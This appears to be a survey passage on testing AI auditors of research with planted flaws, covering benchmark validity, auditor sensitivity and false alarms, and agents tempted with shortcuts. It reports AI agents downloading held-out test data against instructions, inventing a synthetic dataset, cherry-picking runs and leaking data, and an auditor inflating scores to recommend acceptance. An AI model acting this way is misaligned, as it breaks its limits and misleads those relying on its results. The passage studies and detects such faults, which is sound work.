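The pipeline behind *Tampered ML* checks for several of these problems before it admits a pair, and language models run all the checks. The 1,858 pairs come from 981 papers that three large machine-learning conferences selected for talks or spotlights between 2024 and 2026. A language model extracts the facts of one experiment from a paper, including the data, procedure, metrics and controls, and marks anything the paper leaves out as unspecified. The pipeline then turns these facts into a prose design, plans a flaw and edits a copy of the design to include it.

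| Gate | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Faithful facts | The extracted facts match the paper |
| Faithful prose | The original design matches the facts |
| Complete original | The original design is consistent and makes sense on its own |
| Real departure | The edited detail differs from the paper and does not match another variant that the paper also ran |
| Different experiment | No single way of running the experiment would satisfy both designs |
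| Findable flaw | A reader can detect the flaw without consulting the paper |
| No giveaway | No odd wording or stray comment shows which design is the altered one |

Several checkers vote on each of the two faithfulness gates, and the majority decides. A candidate that fails a gate gets one repair or retry before the pipeline discards it. The pipeline then puts the surviving pairs into a common format and checks them again. The edits change a median of 2.0% of the text, and always less than 10%, which leaves less room for accidental differences.

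The requirement that no single experiment satisfy both designs removes edits that only reword the design, so it is the closest thing here to a test for equivalent mutants. But none of the gates tests whether the altered experiment is worse. A design that reports the median instead of the mean would pass them all, as long as the original paper did not report both. Whether such a change counts as a flaw depends on the judgment of the model that proposed it.

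### What human reviewers rejected

People with graduate training in machine learning then reviewed 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair. Each reviewer first saw the two designs in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or marked the comparison unclear. The reviewer then learned which design had been altered and the intended flaw, and judged the pair valid, ambiguous or invalid.

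They judged 166 pairs (79%) valid, 27 ambiguous and 17 invalid, but the sample was chosen to include many pairs that strong models had got wrong. To correct for this, *Tampered ML* groups the pairs by how many of three strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) had solved them. A model solves a pair if it chooses the original design regardless of which design comes first.

| Models that solved the pair | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid |
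|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 52 (66%) |
| One | 229 | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 38 (93%) |

Weighting each group's rate by its size in the benchmark gives the estimate for the whole:

(290 × 52/79 + 229 × 32/43 + 376 × 44/47 + 963 × 38/41) ÷ 1,858 ≈ 0.86

The 95% interval runs from 81% to 91%. It covers only sampling error, and is valid only if the reviewed pairs in each group resemble the rest of that group. They may not, because 82 of the 210 reviewed pairs came from outside the benchmark, in a wider pool of papers chosen to suit the reviewers' expertise.

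In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it made the experiment clearly worse. They saw a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a concern whose importance depended on something unstated. The gates were not designed to stop such mutants. Other rejected flaws were real but too small to matter, lacked context that a reader would need, or relied on a mechanism that the reviewer doubted.

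The reviewers' blind choices give some reason for caution about the 86%. Reviewers preferred the original in 123 pairs, and later judged 114 of those valid and none invalid. They preferred the altered design in 73 pairs, but judged 46 of those valid after reading a description of the flaw. Some reviewers had presumably missed a real flaw and recognised it once they saw it described, while others may have deferred to the description. Counting only the pairs where reviewers preferred the original and later confirmed the flaw would give 114 of 210, or 54%, but that is too strict because people miss real flaws too.

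Other benchmarks report similar validity rates. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and used a model to discard edits that looked like typos or were not errors. A manual check of 40 of the remaining errors found 33 valid, five ambiguous and two that were not errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors meant to break a paper's main claims. Human annotators accepted 53 of 59 errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 written by GPT-5. Most of the rejected errors restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. A model had already screened the errors for this problem and discarded fewer than 1%.

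### Hard mutants are more often invalid

An experimenter learns most from the faults that auditors miss, but these are also the faults most likely to be invalid. In *Tampered ML*, reviewers accepted 66% of the pairs that all three models had missed, compared with about 93% of those that at least two had solved. If these rates hold across the whole benchmark, the 290 pairs that no model solved make up only 16% of all pairs but contain about 39% of the invalid ones.

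The reason is simple. A good auditor ought to pass a mutant that has nothing wrong with it, so invalid mutants pile up among the survivors. Suppose a set has *v* valid mutants and *i* invalid ones, and an auditor catches a share *s* of the valid ones and correctly leaves the invalid ones alone. Then

invalid share of survivors = i ÷ (i + v(1 − s))

With 90 valid mutants and 10 invalid ones, an auditor that catches half of the real faults leaves 55 survivors, of which 18% are invalid. An auditor that catches 95% leaves 14 or 15, of which about 69% are invalid. The same set of mutants therefore becomes less useful as auditors improve, because a larger share of the survivors are mistakes in the answer key.

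This also biases the mutation score. If an auditor catches 80 of 100 mutants, and 7% of the caught mutants and 34% of the missed ones are invalid, then it has caught about 74 real faults and missed about 13. Its score on valid mutants is 85% rather than 80%.

Difficulty filters make the problem worse, but benchmark makers have good reason to use them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in ten psychology papers and found the first set so basic that current models solved it at once. *Tampered ML* drops pairs that a panel of models solves in both orders, and states that this is not a check on validity. The arithmetic above suggests that the filter lowers validity, since it removes good pairs faster than bad ones. The accuracies also apply to a selection of harder pairs, of which Claude Opus 5 solved 77.9%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

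Xi and colleagues filtered harder still. They gave each error back to the model that had written it and threw out the ones it could find. Of GPT-5's 9,154 errors, 7% got through this and the earlier filters, compared with 39% of Gemini's 4,025. Yet the annotators accepted slightly more of GPT-5's errors, so severe filtering does not have to ruin validity if the errors are good to begin with. (With 59 errors from each model, a difference of four could be chance.)

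Telling the auditor that a flaw exists can help separate the missed faults it can recognise from those it can't. *Tampered ML* tried this on 896 pairs that at least one of the three models had failed. When the prompt disclosed that one design contained a deliberate flaw, both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more accurate, and naming the type of flaw helped them further. The models could evidently recognise many of the flaws they had missed. In their earlier answers, they had often mentioned the right problem but excused it as standard practice or given it too little weight.

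If an auditor catches a flaw only after disclosure, the evidence for it was probably there to find. If the auditor still misses the flaw when the prompt names its type, a person should check the pair of designs before counting the miss against the auditor. However, disclosure cannot show that a flaw matters, because a model asked to name the tampered design may pick the odder one without thinking it is worse. Accuracy measured this way also does not describe ordinary review, where reviewers are not told of a flaw or given a clean version to compare. Models were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they had to rate each design on its own than in the comparable test with pairs.

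### Faults that the evidence cannot show

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors at three levels of severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. A program accepted an edit if the text to be replaced occurred exactly once, the replacement differed from it, the citation keys stayed the same and the paper still compiled. These are sensible checks on form, but they don't test whether the edit created a fault that anyone could find.

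One of the subtle errors changed the number of galaxies in a table row from 47,279 to 47,269. According to the record of this edit, the abstract still gives a sample of about 290,000. That figure is too rounded to show a difference of ten. Unless the paper also gives an exact total, an auditor who misses the change has done nothing wrong.

Omissions raise the same difficulty, as they did in Waks and Glocker's incomplete packages. Litvak made the harder errors by deleting text, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of pre-registration (filing a study's plan before collecting data) and a statement that the paper reported every measure. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would ask about unreported measures. That seems right, but many honest papers also lack such a statement, so a fair test can require only that the reviewer ask.

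### Phrases that gave the fault away

An auditor can also catch a planted fault for the wrong reason. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened during the development of ARGUS, a system that audits a common kind of policy study. These studies compare how an outcome such as emissions changed in places that adopted a policy and in places that did not. The comparison is sound only if several assumptions hold, chiefly that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the policy. ARGUS checks the reported evidence on eleven such points.

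To test the detector, the team wrote a short synthetic study with good evidence on all eleven points and planted one flaw at a time. Their first method added a sentence that named the flaw, such as a statement that the two groups already differed before the policy began. The detector searched for those same phrases, so its score of 1.000 showed only that it could find phrases planted for it to match.

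The team then made larger changes to the text. For some flaws, they removed the whole section, figure or table that held the evidence. For others, they rewrote a section to describe a bad design in the words a flawed paper might use. An automatic check now rejects any altered study that contains a phrase on the keyword detector's list. Of eleven flaws planted this way, the keyword detector caught two and ARGUS caught eight. The keyword detector missed the deletion of the section on placebo tests because another section still contained the word "placebo".

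Deleting a passage removes the telltale phrase but weakens the claim that the mutant is faulty. Zhang and colleagues point out that a missing section shows only that the assumption lacks reported support, not that it is false. Rewriting the passage avoids this problem because the study then explicitly describes a bad design. However, the phrase check covers only the phrases on its list, so the rewritten sections could share some other habit of wording that a different detector would learn. The same people also designed the eleven points, the list of flaws and the planting method, and they treat the detection rates as a test of internal consistency.

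Another check is to audit the clean twin. Claude Opus 4.8, running the same audit, flagged all 22 rewritten flaws in a larger set, but in 18 of the 22 cases it also flagged the clean study on the same point. In those 18 cases, the flag is not evidence that the model noticed the planted flaw.

Asking auditors for their reasons also helps show whether they found the planted flaw or reacted to stray wording. *Tampered ML* examines 8,781 cases in which a model chose the original design in one order and the altered design in the other. A second model read the reasoning behind each correct choice. In 85.5% of cases, the first model had named the planted flaw and correctly explained why it was a flaw. In nearly all the rest, it had pointed to the altered detail but given a different reason. Only eight cases showed no sign that it had found a flaw. If stray wording had given away the answer, correct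 choices with no relevant reason should have been much more common.

### When the mutant generator is at fault

The program that makes and scores the mutants can itself contain errors. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) applied mutation testing to benchmarks for AI-written chip designs. Each of the 60 main tasks in Bhadra's own benchmark has a testbench, the hardware counterpart of a test suite, meant to catch at least 95% of its mutants. Bhadra first reported that all 60 testbenches met this target.

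For 12 of the tasks, the generator left out a handwritten list of 72 mutants that the maintainer had reasoned were equivalent. Bhadra ran them all against the real tests, which caught 36, so at least half of the list was mistaken. The other 36 survived these tests but may still not be equivalent. Without the list, 49 testbenches met the target.

An outside review then found that the score also gave credit for mutants the testbench had not caught. Of 1,245 mutants, 96 did not compile, but the program had counted them as caught. It had also credited the testbench with catching a few that only a separate mathematical check had exposed. Correcting the count reduced the number of testbenches that met the target to 46.

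The review found a worse bug. If the hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed with the same setup error, and the program reported a perfect score. Bhadra reproduced this on one task, where the program reported 11 out of 11. The program now runs the unaltered design first and stops if that run fails.

All of these errors could occur with research records. If a leakage mutant's training script crashes, any auditor that runs it will report a problem, even one that can't recognise leakage. If a results file fails to load, the auditor may flag every project in the set. Running the clean twins through the whole procedure first would expose both problems. The handwritten list is also a reason to be cautious about human judgement, since the person who decides that a surviving mutant is equivalent often has an interest in a higher score.

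### Resemblance to agents' own faults

To make their mutants realistic, Sun and colleagues studied the errors that language models commonly make in software tasks and turned them into five strategies for planting bugs. Tests written by language models caught an average of 39.81% of the new mutants, compared with 71.04% of mutants made by conventional methods. Sun and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign of greater realism. But their pipeline also ran ten generated test suites on each candidate and kept only candidates that evaded more than three, so some of the drop must come from selecting mutants that are hard to catch, and a mutant can be hard to catch without resembling a real bug.

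There is less evidence that planted research faults resemble real ones. Litvak spread the errors evenly over categories, and Zubeldia and colleagues used a fixed scheme of types and severities. Both acknowledge that real papers may contain a different mix. The flaws in *Tampered ML* came from a model that deliberately spoiled good experiments by human researchers, and a model that overlooks a problem in its own experiment may make different errors. For example, Agent Laboratory made up a synthetic dataset although it had a real one, and none of the operators for leakage, metric misuse or cherry-picking would produce that fault.

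An experimenter could test whether planted faults resemble natural ones by mixing them with faults of the same type that agents have committed and asking experts which were planted. If the experts do no better than chance, the planted faults look natural. They may still occur in the wrong proportions, so the experimenter would also have to count how often each type occurs in agents' work.

### Rules for rejecting mutants

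Every rule for rejecting mutants also changes what the remaining mutants measure. An experimenter should set the rules before any auditor sees the mutants, keep the rejected mutants, and publish how many of each fault type each rule rejected. The table includes rules based on what auditors catch because people use them, although these rules measure difficulty, not validity.

| Reject the mutant if | How to check | Bias this introduces |
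|---|---|---|
| It does not run, or its clean twin fails in the same setup | Run both before the audit | Favours small edits to short, sturdy projects |
| The result moves by less than a set margin | Compare clean and faulty runs on the same splits | Removes bad practice that happened to do no harm; favours small datasets and weak models, where leaks tend to add most |
| An expert could defend the change | Ask two reviewers, who first compare the versions blind | Removes disputed choices of metric and leaves the blatant ones |
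| Nobody can point to the evidence | Give a person the answer key and the auditor's files | Removes omissions, and much of cherry-picking with them |
| Something other than the fault gives it away | Hide the faulty passage and ask which version is the mutant | Favours changed numbers over rewritten arguments |
| It resembles no known natural fault | Compare it with faults from agents' real projects | Leaves out the kinds of fault that nobody has caught yet |
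| The tester reasons that it is equivalent | Run it anyway and have someone else review it | Raises the score when the tester is wrong |
| Every auditor catches it | Try it on a panel of models | Lowers scores, most of all for the models on the panel, and raises the share of invalid mutants |
| No auditor catches it | Try it on a panel of models | Raises scores and hides blind spots that the auditors share |

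## How many planted faults auditors catch

Auditors have caught from 6% to 100% of planted faults, and much of that variation comes from what they could read. An auditor with only the paper cannot see how the code split the data, and even one with every log may be unable to tell whether anyone had planned the missing runs.

An auditor's sensitivity is the share of faulty records that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean records that it flags. The gap between them matters more than either rate alone. An auditor that flags records at random flags about the same share of faulty and clean records, so its gap is about zero whether it flags 10%, 50% or 90% of them. A perfect auditor has a gap of 100 points.

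### The paper alone

Medical journals tested human reviewers with planted errors long before AI systems wrote reviews. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues described sending a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. About half returned a review, and those who did mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average.

AI reviewers can miss what a paper leaves out, such as the seven deletions in Litvak's test that no system caught.

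Luo and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing more than the paper. They assembled 200 finished agent projects for each of four faults, half of them with the fault and half without. The faults were leakage, metric misuse, and two forms of cherry-picking (reporting only the run with the best test score, and choosing easy datasets). Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so the experimenters planted them by hand. The cherry-picked examples apparently came from the agents themselves.

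The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from May 2025. It read the task description and the paper, with or without the logs and code, and answered yes or no.

| Fault | Faulty examples | Paper alone: sensitivity | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: sensitivity | With logs and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Planted | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | Planted | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
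| Reporting only the best run | Agents' own | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Choosing easy datasets | Agents' own | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| All four | | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor gave the right answer 51.4% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve. For leakage, it flagged sound projects nine percentage points more often than leaky ones, but with 100 projects of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

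The leakage result was nearly inevitable because Luo and colleagues planted the fault in the code and logs. If they left the papers unchanged, the papers contained no information about the leak, and no reader could have done better than chance. A natural leak would have raised the paper's reported score, and an unusually high score sometimes makes a reviewer suspicious. The experiment shows that a leak can leave no trace in a paper, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

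### What logs and code add

With the logs and code, the auditor's accuracy rose to 74.0%. Sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate rose most for leakage, from -9 points to 61. For selective reporting of runs, it rose from 7 points to 40. The larger gain for leakage makes sense, because a few lines of code can prove a leak, while an auditor who suspects selective reporting has to compare the paper with the logs of every run.

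An error in the prompt may also help explain the lower figure. The published prompt for selective reporting describes that fault correctly but ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the auditor received the same wording, some of its wrong answers were about data leakage rather than selective reporting.

These rates probably overstate what the same model would catch in ordinary review. Each prompt named the fault and listed four things to check, such as whether the project had tuned any settings on the test set, and reviewers normally don't get such hints. However, the much stronger models available by late 2026 might catch more. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals ask for both logs and code, but the experiment provided the two together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

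The false alarms are a serious weakness. Even with the full record, the auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects, and 42% when the question was whether the datasets were too easy, which people would often disagree about too.

### Finding the evidence in a long record

Newer models do far better when the record contains a plain contradiction. *DiscoveryAgent* introduces a research system of the same name that saves each step of its work in a tree of checkpoints. Its builders had the system classify variable stars and took 50 claims from its report. They altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better, then asked an auditor to find the false ones and cite evidence from the trace. They ran this test with five different selections of 25 claims to alter.

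They scored the auditors by F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged claims that really were false:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + false claims)

The best auditor, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.965 with the trace. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 false claims and wrongly flagged one true claim would score 0.96. With the report alone, the average was 0.268.

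The second figure, 0.268, is lower than the score for flagging every claim, which is 2 × 25 ÷ (50 + 25), or 0.67. So the auditor without the trace can't have flagged claims freely. It would get 0.268 with about four flags if all of them were right, or about nine if half were. It evidently had little evidence to use and flagged few claims, which is more useful than the near-random flagging in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

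The same test on two other research systems gave lower scores, even though the auditors had the traces. One of the systems, Kosmos, had reported that 44.3% of the stars had brightness measurements in one colour band, and the planted fault changed this to 58.7%. Three of six auditors noticed the change. The others missed it because the summary they read gave only a pointer to the file with the true figure.

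The worst miss was another omission, in the altered report for the third system, a coding agent working in a loop. The report left out a warning, included in the system's trace, that the agent had used the same validation set to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was spread over several experiments and no single file recorded the reuse.

The comparison between systems needs some caution because the builders of one system ran the comparison, and each system had its own set of 50 claims. More importantly, every altered claim disagreed with its trace. A leak that an agent logs and reports consistently would not produce that disagreement.

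The builders also tested human reviewers. They generated a paper from one of the system's protein-modelling runs and planted errors in it that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, while the other four also had the saved checkpoints and an audit agent that could search them.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
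|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

This is a large difference for such a small test. The test doesn't separate the effect of the extra records from the effect of the assistant, and a person may be unable to read that much code in an hour. Still, the result suggests that giving a human reviewer the code is not enough without help searching it.

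Some of the 39 findings that matched no planted error may have been natural faults, because the paper described a real run. An audit of that run found a natural fault, in which the system had downloaded held-out test data after being told not to. The builders restored an earlier checkpoint, tightened the controls and repeated the affected rounds. But some objections were wrong. In one session the audit agent reported a numerical error, the reviewer pointed to a figure that explained the numbers, and the agent withdrew the objection.

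### Structured records

Organising the record makes many faults, but not all, easier to catch. Liu and colleagues designed research packages that keep claims, experiments, code and results in separate, linked files. They looked for the 115 planted faults with the Rigor Auditor, an AI agent that checks, without running any code, whether the evidence supports the claims.

| Planted fault | Caught |
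|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the record lists as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
| A claim turns a narrow result into a universal one | 23 of 23 |
| A claim no longer states what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment is linked to no existing claim | 5 of 23 |
| All | 95 of 115 |

The auditor caught 83% of the planted faults overall, including 98% of the faults in claims but only 22% of the experiments not linked to any claim. The overall rate depends on how common each type of fault is, and the five types were equally common in this test. If half the planted faults had been unlinked experiments, the same auditor would have caught about 60%.

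Of the five faults, the unlinked experiment is the closest to an unreported result, because its result is in the record but none of the project's claims mentions it. Liu and colleagues rated this fault as minor, which is fair if the only problem is a broken link. But if an agent runs a method ten times and reports only the best run, the nine experiments that no claim mentions are the main evidence of cherry-picking.

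The auditor missed these experiments because it started from the claims and looked up the evidence for each, so it had no reason to open an experiment that no claim led to. To find one, it would have had to list every experiment and check each against the claims. A short program can do that, and Liu and colleagues propose using one. The program would still miss any experiment the agent hadn't recorded.

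The results table has no false-alarm rate, so the gap between sensitivity and false alarms is unknown. The scoring was also fairly generous. A finding counted if it concerned the same claim or experiment as the planted fault, so an auditor could in principle get credit for objecting to the right claim for the wrong reason.

### Explicit rules

A program can catch every fault of a certain kind if somebody first states exactly what the paper claims. ARATest, a library built by He and colleagues, works this way. For each claim, a person or an AI agent declares which numbers to compare, on which datasets, in which direction, and with what allowance for rounding. The program then reads the paper's tables and reports whether the claim holds, is violated, or can't be settled from the numbers.

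If the claim is that a new method beats an old one on four named datasets, the declaration specifies the two columns and four rows and requires the new method's number to be higher in each row. A fifth dataset on which the old method wins doesn't violate the claim, because the claim covers only the four named datasets.

He and colleagues used four mutation operators to make such claims false:

- exchange the new method's number with the old method's;
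- change one number by one unit in its last printed digit;
- shift the old method's number past the point where the comparison reverses;
- shift the new method's number past that point.

The shifts went past the reversal point by 1, 2, 5 or 10 units of the last digit, or by the whole original margin. A program confirmed that each edit had changed only the intended cells and had made the claim false. Few research mutants get such a strict validity check. This produced 553 mutants, but all came from tables in two papers.

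ARATest caught all 553 planted faults. Two model judges, both running GPT-6 Luna, had the same numbers as ARATest and its rule written out in words. One caught 342 faults, and the other, which could also use a calculator, caught 319. A catch counted only if the auditor pointed to a comparison that the fault had affected. None of the three raised a false alarm on the 19 clean controls.

Most of the judges' errors came from stopping too early or accepting a number that broke the rule. One judge accepted 84.75 when the requirement was to beat 84.77. The judges were also inconsistent. In five attempts at each of 504 distinct inputs, the plain judge gave the same verdict every time on 396 inputs, and the judge with the calculator did so on only 259. The calculator had little chance to help, because the judge called it for only 44 inputs in its first attempts, and 37 of those attempts then hit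 a length limit.

ARATest's perfect score assumes that every declaration matches its claim. Writing such declarations is the hard part, and it was already done before the planted-fault test began. When He and colleagues had an AI agent write declarations for 243 claims from 33 research packages, only 54 claims got one that was faithful to the claim and matched to the necessary evidence. ARATest could decide 40 of those. The 553 catches therefore show that ARATest is reliable when given a correct declaration, but most of the 243 claims had none.

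The clean controls provide little evidence about false alarms. An auditor that wrongly flags 15% of sound records would still flag none of 19 independent ones about 5% of the time, and these 19 were not independent because they came from the same two papers. The program that determined the correct answers also shared part of its code with ARATest, so a mistake in reading the tables could have affected both.

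Where a rule does exist, it can find errors that readers overlook. Eight of the 40 decided claims conflicted with their evidence. Four came from mistakes in converting the papers into packages, and two were numerical errors that the papers' authors later confirmed. One of those papers reported that its method trained 8.4 times faster than another, but dividing the training times in its table gives 8.66.

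ARATest in this form would miss most of the research faults that matter here. If a leak makes a new model score higher than an older method, the claim that the new model is better agrees with every number in the regenerated table, so the program will report that the claim holds. It will do the same if the table contains only the best of ten runs. A rule about reported numbers can detect contradictions among them, but it cannot show that an honest experiment would have produced different numbers.

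### A record of what was approved

An auditor can't recognise a missing run as a fault without knowing that the run was expected. Waks and Glocker propose starting every project with a study contract, a record that somebody approves before the work starts and that the agent cannot edit afterwards. It fixes the question, the data, the methods to compare, the metrics, the list of expected runs and the evidence each claim will need. It also lists the changes the agent may make on its own.

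The earlier example of two identical packages, both without a file that only one of the plans required, can be put in terms of the two rates. Let *p* be the probability that an auditor who cannot see the plans flags such a package. For the faulty package *p* is the auditor's sensitivity, and for the sound one it is the false-alarm rate. So

sensitivity − false-alarm rate = p − p = 0

A better model may have a different *p*, but the gap is still zero. The same argument applies to leakage when the auditor has only the paper and the leak left no trace in it.

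The test by Waks and Glocker fits this argument, since only one or two of the 18 model judges flagged each omission. However, the prompt listed an undeclared data split and a missing results file among the defects to look for, but also included the statement that absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect. With a different instruction, the judges might have flagged more of the packages with omissions, and presumably more of the sound ones too.

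The judges were generally cautious. In 144 judgments on the clean packages, they raised one false alarm and abstained 63 times. Across all the packages, they were right in 178 of the 179 cases where they gave a verdict, but they gave none in the other 109, more than a third of the total. Reporting only their accuracy when they gave a verdict would make them look almost perfect and hide how often they abstained.

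A contract also helps with metric misuse. If an agent computes two metrics and reports the higher one, the logs show that it had a choice, but only the contract can show which metric it was supposed to report. The contract has to be detailed enough to cover settings such as batch size (the number of examples a model processes in each training step), which looks technical but can affect the result. Unless it specifies whether the agent may change the batch size, an auditor who finds a different one cannot tell whether this is a fault.

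This small test left two limits of contracts untested. A check against the plan will pass a project that follows a bad plan exactly. Research also changes direction for good reasons, and a strict check might flag every such change. Waks and Glocker's checking program raised no false alarms on the eight clean packages, but none of them contained a legitimate change of plan.

### Checks inside a working pipeline

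An auditor can also be part of a system that produces research, where its false alarms waste time and sometimes lead to lost results. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (Zhou, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that analyses X-ray observations of black holes and other objects. When the agents need a new analysis tool, one of them writes it. Automatic checks then run the tool's tests and search its text for phrases that often accompany invented data. If the tool passes, a model from a different company usually reviews the code alongside the instructions for writing it.

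Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of the toolkit and also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect. The reviewer was GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Planted defect | Number | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by the reviewer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong results, such as a flipped sign | 19 | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, such as an unexplained fixed constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
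| Missing files or descriptions | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects designed to pass the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| All defects | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |
| Controls | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

The pipeline stopped 64 of the 65 defects. Without the reviewer, 46 defects would have entered the toolkit. But it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, or 58%.

Not all of those 40 rejections were mistakes. The reviewer objected to the controls mainly because it considered their tests inadequate, and Zhou concedes that most such objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or the code. The controls had no planted faults, but a strict reviewer will find natural faults in ordinary work. An experimenter who counts each of these as a false alarm will underrate the reviewer.

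Even so, the rejections made one attempt to reproduce a published analysis less complete. The pipeline allows five submissions of each tool, and the reviewer rejected all five versions of one tool, for reasons such as its reuse of old output files. The agents went on without the tool and recovered only 8 of the 14 published measurements. Two other runs on the same task, with the same models, recovered all 14.

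Zhou tried eight models as the reviewer. They stopped between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The three GPT models stopped the most defects but also rejected the most controls, so they may have caught more defects partly because they reject more readily overall. Verdicts also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the test with one of the automatic checks turned off, the reviewer rejected the code containing the only defect that had got through before.

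Most of these defects were ordinary programming errors, and none was cherry-picking. The high score shows that a current model can review a small piece of scientific code closely when given the code's purpose, but not that it could find unreported runs in the logs of a whole project.

### Which evidence exposes which fault

The tests used different models, projects and scoring rules, so their percentages can't be ranked together. But their results are fairly consistent about what an auditor needs to catch each kind of fault.

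| Fault | Evidence that is usually not enough | Evidence with which auditors caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Paper | Code and logs |
| Metric misuse | Paper | Task description, code and logs; probably better with an approved plan |
| Runs left out of the paper but present in the logs | Paper, or a review that starts from the claims | A comparison of every run with the paper |
| Runs or files missing from the whole record | Any finished record | An approved list of what should be there |
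| A reported number that contradicts the record | Report alone | An organised trace; for contradictions within tables, an explicit rule |
| A claim broader than its evidence | | The claim and its evidence side by side |

The evidence is thinnest for the second and third rows. The evidence on metric misuse comes from a single experiment with an older model. That model caught two thirds of the cases where runs were left out of the paper when it had all the logs. The Rigor Auditor's low score on unlinked experiments suggests that having the files is not enough unless the auditor goes through them systematically.

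### Naming the fault and rejecting the record

An auditor can reject a faulty record without noticing the planted fault. It may reject almost everything, or it may have found a different, real fault. Counting every rejection as a catch can therefore overstate how well auditors recognise planted faults such as leakage or cherry-picking.

The astrophysics reviewer's results show why the stated reason for a rejection matters. The reviewer stopped 46 of the 47 defects that reached it. Random rejection at the 58% rate seen for the controls would have stopped only about 27, but the result is still hard to interpret because the reviewer rejected so many controls. Zhou therefore had a language model read the reviewer's reasons. In 44 of the 46 rejections, the reviewer had named the planted defect, which it could not have done by rejecting code indiscriminately.

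With the tables that He and colleagues altered, the two ways of counting give very different results.

| Auditor | Planted faults | Named the planted fault | Rejected the claim for another real violation | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 553 | 342 (62%) | 127 | 469 (85%) |
| Model judge with calculator | 553 | 319 (58%) | 75 | 394 (71%) |

Many of the records had more than one fault. In one of the two papers, the unaltered table already broke the rule in a different place, so a judge could correctly reject all 265 of that paper's mutants without noticing what the experimenters had changed. In one answer, the judge objected that 10.9 was less than 11.0, but the planted fault was in a comparison of 29.8 with 30.8. The 85% figure is relevant to an editor who wants to keep a false claim out of a journal, and the 62% figure to an experimenter who wants to know whether the judge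 can find a particular kind of fault.

An auditor can also name the fault and still accept the record. In 22 of 23 packages, the Rigor Auditor marked the claim that revived a dead end as a critical problem but did not lower the corresponding score as far as its instructions required. In 17 of the 23, it rounded its average up just enough to recommend acceptance. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model should list its findings and a fixed formula should turn them into a grade.

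An auditor's score also depends on the rule for deciding whether it named the right fault. Matching by location is lenient, because an auditor may object to the right claim for an irrelevant reason. Requiring exact details can be too strict. For example, the scoring used by He and colleagues rejected 26 pieces of evidence from the judges as arithmetic errors because each gave a margin of the right size with the opposite sign. The prompt had not said which number to subtract from which. Luo and colleagues asked their auditor to explain every answer but scored only the yes or no, so the 83% for leakage may include projects it flagged for other reasons.

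## Testing the agents themselves with planted opportunities

To find out how often a research agent takes a shortcut, an experimenter has to offer it one and watch. But an agent may take the shortcut for an innocent reason. Agent Laboratory, for example, reported only the shape measure because the instructions listed it first.

### Isolating one choice

The usual remedy is to run the same project in two versions that differ only in what the agent would gain from the shortcut:

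effect of the temptation = share of runs with the shortcut when it pays − share when it does not

For Agent Laboratory, with the shape measure listed first, this is 100% − 100% = 0.

The set-up also has to give the agent both an honest option and the shortcut, and record what the agent does. The instructions should not name the fault. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research models, a supervisor wants to publish one significant result and suppress the other eleven experiments. The model has to rate this instruction for scientific soundness, but the prompt mentions selective reporting and the missing correction for multiple comparisons. A model can pass by knowing some statistics, which is weak evidence of what it would do with twelve results of its own and a paper to write.

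### An invented task and 20 datasets

Luo and colleagues used the same invented task, classifying rows of coloured shapes, in all four of their experiments on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. A hidden rule accepts rows that meet all of several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol, and rejects the rest. Because the task was new, the training data of the language models inside the two systems could not have included its data or solutions.

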